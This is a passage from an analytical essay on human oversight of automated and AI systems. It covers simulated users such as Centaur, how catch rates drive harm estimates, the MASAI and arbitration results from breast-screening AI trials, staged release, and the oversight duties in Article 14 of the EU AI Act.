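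Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the prompts for the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. They removed the instructions, replaced them with a false instruction to always press J, or removed everything except the choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false, and on two when only the choices remained.

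The test with the false instruction is less convincing than it seems. Centaur was predicting people who had never seen that instruction, and the record of their choices showed that they did not always press J, so a good predictor should have ignored it. The results with only the choices are stronger evidence of a shortcut, because that version contained no information about the task. But Centaur predicted significantly better with the full text than with any of the altered versions, so it must have used some information about the task. Liu and Ding also say that their results don't rule out the general approach.

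The more serious problem with using models as simulated participants is that a model can predict a person's next choice well without behaving like a person. Suppose an operator uses an aid 50 times, sees it fail, and does the next 50 tasks by hand. A model that always predicts a repeat of the operator's last choice will be right 98 times out of 99. But if the model has to make the choices itself, starting with the aid, it will keep using it even after the aid fails.

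In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues found this problem in Centaur. In one test, the first of two slot machines paid out 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, until the odds switched after 50 trials. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama did, but when each model played by itself, Centaur adapted less well to the switch, and in some runs it never changed machines. The comparison data for this test came from a standard mathematical model of learning, not from people. In a second task, which did have human data, people explored more when they had more choices left, but Centaur did not. In a third, a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people.

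Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself in three tasks, and the results in their original paper give a partial answer. In the exploration task, its average reward was close to people's (54.1 points against 52.8), and it had a similar tendency to try the less familiar option. But the two teams measured different things, and a model can earn a human-like reward without changing its strategy as people do. Binz and colleagues also report that Centaur, like people, predicted human players well in economic games but artificial ones badly. This is evidence against the idea that it would fit any pattern equally well, but it doesn't explain why Centaur never changed machines in some runs.

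Other critics object to Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that successful prediction doesn't explain anything and that the model behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues found its short-term memory and reaction times very different from people's. Namazova and colleagues acknowledge that an engineer doesn't need a simulated user to explain the mind. But a simulated user with a superhuman memory would be no use for testing whether an operator forgets a warning.

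### Complacency and first failures

None of these studies simulated complacency over long use or the response to a first failure. The slot-machine task comes closest, because a machine that has mostly paid out suddenly stops. But the player sees the result of every choice, whereas an operator may never learn that an aid has missed something. The machine also failed on 20 per cent of trials from the beginning, so the switch wasn't its first failure.

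Language models prompted to act as users seem poorly suited to studying complacency. In the attentional account, people stop looking at a display because they are busy and looking rarely reveals a problem. A language model processes all the text in its prompt, including the warning that a busy person would miss. It also starts each conversation without habits formed over previous weeks. A researcher could describe those habits in the prompt ("you have approved 1,000 requests and no longer read them"), but the simulation would then only reproduce the researcher's assumption.

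A fairer test would give the simulated user a long record of successful use and a second task, and let it choose what to check. Researchers could then see whether it reproduced a known result, such as the finding that people miss more of an aid's failures when its reliability is constant than when it varies. The test would need a new task with new human data, because the model may have been trained on reports of the original experiments.

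### Which uses are justified?

Finding faults in a design is the easiest use of simulated users to justify, because a developer can often confirm a fault without knowing whether the simulated user was realistic. Giving a British patient the Australian emergency number, as an assistant did in one of Bean and colleagues' conversations with real people, is a fault whoever is asking. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) describes UXAgent, a system that uses simulated users to look for usability problems on web pages. However, a simulation that finds no faults is weak evidence that none exist, particularly for faults that appear only when a customer is vague or annoyed.

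Simulated users can also help researchers decide what to test on people. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of how people choose by running experiments on Centaur, and the researchers then compared the theories with ten experiments on real people. According to the paper's title, such theories can generalise to humans, and comparing them with human data will show which ones don't.

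Ranking designs is riskier. It works if the simulation is wrong by about the same amount for every design, so that the errors cancel out. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* cites a system called AgentA/B that detected improvements between versions of an interface, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* considers simulated users valuable for broad comparisons of models. But suppose one medical assistant asks follow-up questions and another answers immediately. With real patients, who leave out symptoms, the first might be right 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. With simulated patients who describe everything at the start, both might score 75 per cent, and the developer would see no reason to prefer the better one. (These figures are invented.)

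The choice of simulated user can also affect the results as much as the choice of design. Seshadri and colleagues found that the same agent succeeded in 67 per cent of tasks when Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 76 per cent when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who sees a five-point difference between two designs should at least check that it remains when a different model plays the customer.

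Of the uses for simulated people, estimating real failure rates has the least support. Running more simulated conversations reduces an estimate's margin of error but doesn't make it more accurate. Bean and colleagues estimated from 300 simulated conversations that patients would name a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 5.5 points. With 30,000 conversations, the margin would have been about half a point, but the estimate would still have been at least 26 points too high. A random sample of three real people would typically be wrong by about 27 points, so by the measure used in the contests on predicting gambles, the 300 simulated conversations were about as useful as asking three people.

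## What can a safety assessment claim when human responses are uncertain?

A safety analyst usually has to estimate the risk of a system before anyone knows how people will respond to it. Suppose a system makes an error once in 100 uses, and a person checks its output and can stop an error from causing harm. If the person catches 90 per cent of the errors, one use in 1,000 ends in harm (0.01 × 0.1). If the person catches 30 per cent, seven in 1,000 do (0.01 × 0.7).

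Both catch rates are plausible. Skitka's students, for example, rejected only about 35 per cent of their aid's wrong instructions. If a regulator accepts up to 2 harmful uses in 1,000, the system passes only when people catch at least 80 per cent of its errors. An analyst who assumes 90 per cent and reports only the result, 1 in 1,000, hides the assumption that determines whether the system passes. It would be better to report the range from 1 to 7 in 1,000, along with the 80 per cent needed to pass, so that the regulator knows what evidence to ask for. The designer could also make the system more reliable. If it erred no more than once in 350 uses, it would pass even if people caught only 30 per cent of its errors.

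The range of possible harm rates widens when other numbers are uncertain too. If the system's error rate could be between 5 and 20 in 1,000, the rate of harm could be between 0.5 and 14 in 1,000.

### When people and the system miss the same cases

The calculation also assumes that the analyst measured the catch rate on the kinds of errors the system actually makes. This may not be true if the cases that are hard for the system are also hard for people. Suppose that 1,000 of every 10,000 uses are hard, and that most of the system's errors are among them:

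| | Easy uses | Hard uses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| System errors | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Share of errors that people catch | 95% | 45% | 55% |
| Errors that people miss | 1 | 44 | 45 |

If a researcher planted errors at random among all the uses, people would catch 90 per cent of them (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45), and the researcher would predict 1 harmful use in 1,000. The true rate is 4.5 in 1,000. Adding a second person helps less than the analyst might expect. If two people each missed a random 10 per cent of errors, together they would miss one of the 100 errors, but with the catch rates in the table they would miss about 24.

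Breast screening provides some evidence of how much the blind spots of AI and human readers overlap. Interval cancers are diagnosed between screenings, after human readers have cleared the woman's mammogram (breast X-ray). *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's AI system flagged 25 per cent of these cancers on the earlier mammograms, so it didn't share all of the readers' blind spots. It missed the other 75 per cent, but many of those cancers may not have been visible at the time.

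### Testing people on realistic failures

An analyst can narrow the range by giving representative users a failure and counting how many catch it. The users should have their normal workload and see every alert that would accompany the failure, as the NTSB recommended for aircraft. The errors should be ones the system really makes, and some users should see one only after a long run of correct output. If 60 out of 100 people catch their first failure, the true catch rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. In the example, that narrows the estimated rate of harm from between 1 and 7 in 1,000 to between 3 and 5 in 1,000. The test needs many people because each person can face a first failure only once.

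Catching more errors doesn't guarantee more accurate final decisions. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared mammogram readings in which either an AI or a person gave the first opinion and a human reader gave the second. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. But final decisions were less accurate overall with the AI, at 80.8 per cent against 85.0 per cent, because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold chosen for the study.

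The mammograms in that study also included far more cancers than normal. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in 100 has a detectable cancer, so readers may be less alert than they were in the study.

### Measuring the person and the system together

A controlled trial can measure the rate of harm without a separate estimate of how often people catch errors. The largest completed example is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas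 for them.

| Result | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main aim was to show that AI didn't increase interval cancers by more than 20 per cent. It met that aim, with an estimated 12 per cent reduction and a confidence interval from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which carries the journal's press release, presents the 12 per cent reduction as established, but the interval includes zero. The evidence is stronger that AI raised the share of cancers found at screening and cut radiologists'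 readings by 44 per cent.

Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI, but only 11 fewer interval cancers occurred. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Results from later screening rounds should help show how many of each there were.

The trial's results reflect whatever radiologists did with the AI's advice, so an analyst doesn't need to know whether they trusted it too much or too little, at least when assessing a clinic that works in the same way. But the trial took place in one country, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

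The software has also changed since then. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 per cent for the older one. In MASAI, only mammograms with that score went to two radiologists, so an update can change which women get a second reader. MASAI's final results came out more than three years after the last woman joined, so a developer who waited for such a trial before each update could rarely update the software.

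How a clinic combines AI with the people who read its mammograms can matter as much as the software. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, found that using AI to sort mammograms by risk reduced recalls (calling women back for more tests) by 11 per cent without reducing the number of cancers found. When the AI replaced one of the two human readers, the effect on recalls ranged from a modest fall to a 90 per cent rise. The largest rises came in studies that recalled a woman if either the AI or the remaining reader flagged her mammogram.

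In British screening, senior readers usually settle such disagreements by looking at the mammograms again, a step called arbitration. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested what arbitration does to the AI's advice. The study took past mammograms from 45,602 women, replaced the second reader's opinion with the AI's, and had 22 readers arbitrate in pairs. Overall, screening with the AI was about as accurate as with two human readers and would have taken an estimated 40 per cent less reading time.

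Arbitration removed much of the AI's potential benefit. Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had flagged 32.4 per cent of the women who later developed interval cancers, compared with 15.4 per cent for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures fell to 8.8 and 5.9 per cent. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly flagged, including 28 with interval cancers and 52 whose cancers were found at the next screening.

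Some of these decisions were more reasonable than they look. Experts had marked the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women, and the AI had pointed to the wrong place in 36 of those cases. Still, an analyst who measured only the AI's accuracy would have predicted many more early diagnoses than the readers' decisions would have produced.

Trials on this scale are expensive, but they can cost little per participant. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, a new British trial will test whether one specialist with AI is enough to read most mammograms. It costs £10 million and aims to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, which works out to about £14 per woman.

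### Releasing a system in stages

Developers can also introduce a system to a few users at a time and expand only if the results are good. Suppose the developer in the opening example allows 1,000 uses and decides in advance to stop there if four or more end in harm. Assuming that the uses are independent and that someone notices every harm, the chance of stopping is about 92 per cent if people catch 30 per cent of errors, and the chance of stopping unnecessarily is about 2 per cent if they catch 90 per cent. But at the 30 per cent catch rate, about seven of the 1,000 uses will have ended in harm, so this approach is hard to justify when each harm is a death.

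A safer first stage adds the system without removing any existing protection. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which human readers screened women as usual and the AI then flagged 1,345 cases for another look. Readers recalled 55 of these women and found 11 cancers. The researchers calculated that a stricter threshold would have flagged 896 cases and still found 10 of the 11. A clinic could use this result to spare its readers hundreds of false alarms before relying on the AI.

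An even more cautious option is to run the system without acting on its output. When researchers did this with Google's AI at 12 British sites, they had to reset the AI's threshold because the new mammograms differed too much from the earlier ones. A trial like this can reveal problems with the software, but not how readers will respond to its advice.

Each stage also has to last long enough for people to form habits, as the drivers in the IIHS studies did. The developer should monitor what people do as well as how often harm occurs. In the example, a fall in the catch rate from 90 to 60 per cent would cause only three extra harmful uses in 1,000, but 100 planted errors would probably reveal the fall.

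### Designing for people who respond late or not at all

The other option is to make the catch rate matter less. If an independent automatic check blocks 90 per cent of the system's errors before they reach the person, the rate of harm falls to between 0.1 and 0.7 in 1,000. Even the pessimistic figure is well below the regulator's limit of 2, so the system passes although the catch rate is as uncertain as before. The FAA's changes to MCAS followed this approach by limiting what one faulty sensor could do.

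Automatic checks have drawbacks too. A check that wrongly blocks 2 per cent of correct outputs will interrupt work about 20 times in every 1,000 uses, and people may look for a way to turn it off. It may also fail on the same hard cases as the system it checks. If it blocks only half the errors, the rate of harm could still be as high as 3.5 in 1,000. Where a safe fallback exists, such as slowing a car or leaving a payment pending, a designer can make it the default when nobody responds in time.

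### The dispute over partial automation

Young and Stanton would avoid giving people the job of catching errors. They propose holding automation back until it can do the whole task. They call this the "cliff-edge" principle because it replaces a gradual handover with a single step to full automation. Their case rests largely on the problems with monitoring and loss of practice that Bainbridge described.

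The principle still allows some automation. Young and Stanton accept traction control and stability control in cars because these do a narrow task that either takes little conscious thought or needs a faster response than a person can manage. For other tasks, they prefer to inform the driver. For example, a car could use the sensors from adaptive cruise control to warn drivers that they are too close to the vehicle in front, but let them control the speed.

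Young and Stanton also discuss the serious objection that waiting to introduce automated cars could lead to more deaths. According to some models, introducing them when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. Young and Stanton reply that these estimates may not account for how much worse people perform when they supervise automation.

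Some experiments support keeping people involved through partial automation. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control of a tracking task with partial and full automation. Manual control produced the most tracking errors, and people responded faster to a monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation. These results don't refute the cliff-edge principle, because people still had monitoring to do under "full" automation, and Young and Stanton object to automation that leaves a person to monitor it.

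The evidence for particular remedies is mixed. Better displays have the strongest support, from the transparency studies that Wickens counted. Training only partly helped the students in Skitka's study, and Tesla drivers learned to silence the reminders meant to keep them attentive.

In principle, a calculation could settle the dispute for a particular task. If a person working alone causes harm in 5 uses out of 1,000, then supervising a system that errs once in 100 uses is safer only if people catch more than half of its errors. Catch rates could be anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent, so either side could be right, and there is good reason to measure the rate before choosing a design.

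The breast-screening results also suggest that the amount of automation matters less than what remains for the person to do. MASAI automated part of the work, but a radiologist still examined every mammogram rather than waiting for the AI to fail. Another trial went further and let AI clear low-risk mammograms without anyone reading them. According to a summary by France's cancer agency (Institut national du cancer, 2026), radiologists' workload fell by 63.6 per cent and the number of cancers detected rose by 15.2 per cent, but recalls increased by 14.8 per cent. In effect, the trial applied the cliff edge to each mammogram, with the AI taking full responsibility for some and leaving the rest to people.

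### What Article 14 requires

The current text of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Providers can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. They must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output automatically.

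These duties don't apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that an amendment in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed the delay partly because harmonised standards and guidance for high-risk systems were lacking.

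A provider can already demonstrate much of what the article asks for, but not always what matters for safety:

| Overseers must be able to | What a provider can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect problems | How often test users detect known errors | How often they would detect errors nobody anticipated |
| Remain aware of automation bias | That they had training and understood it | Whether awareness changes what they do |
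| Disregard or override the output | How often test users reject wrong advice | How often they would after months of good advice |
| Stop the system safely | That the stop button works, and how fast | Whether someone will press it in time |

Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so a provider whose users catch 30 per cent of errors and one whose users catch 90 per cent could both argue that they comply. If both systems made errors equally often, the first would cause seven times as much harm.

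For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, the article requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under the law. Separate checks should work better than the shared monitoring in Skitka's pairs, although two people looking at the same blurred photograph may still make the same mistake.

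### Is human oversight worth requiring?

Critics worry that the requirement will reassure people more than it protects them. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, economic researcher Johannes Walter says too many people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a person is checking it. Another problem is that the provider designs the system, but the deployer decides how many cases each person checks and what else they have to do. If the attentional account is right that complacency depends on competing tasks, a provider can't prevent it through design alone.

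*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours the researcher Green's proposal to replace human oversight with institutional oversight. An organisation would have to justify its use of an AI system and evaluate it, then submit the plan for democratic review and approval. This would shift attention from whether a person is present to whether the arrangement works. But the evaluation would still depend on evidence about how people use the system, and prior approval can't correct individual errors that occur later.

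Defenders can point out that Article 14 presents oversight as a way to reduce risks that may remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, rather than as the only protection. Naming a responsible person also gives people someone to hold accountable for a decision, which may be valuable even if that person doesn't catch every error.

The arbitration results show that human checks can do a lot of good and some harm at the same time. If the clinics had recalled every woman flagged by the AI or the first reader, they would have recalled about 3,900 more women without cancer than they would after arbitration, but also about 117 more women with cancer, including many whose cancers doctors found only later. Whether arbitration is better than recalling all these women depends on how much harm an unnecessary recall does and how much an earlier diagnosis helps. A regulator could ask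 providers to report both numbers, because it could judge the quality of oversight much better from them than from proof that a person was present.
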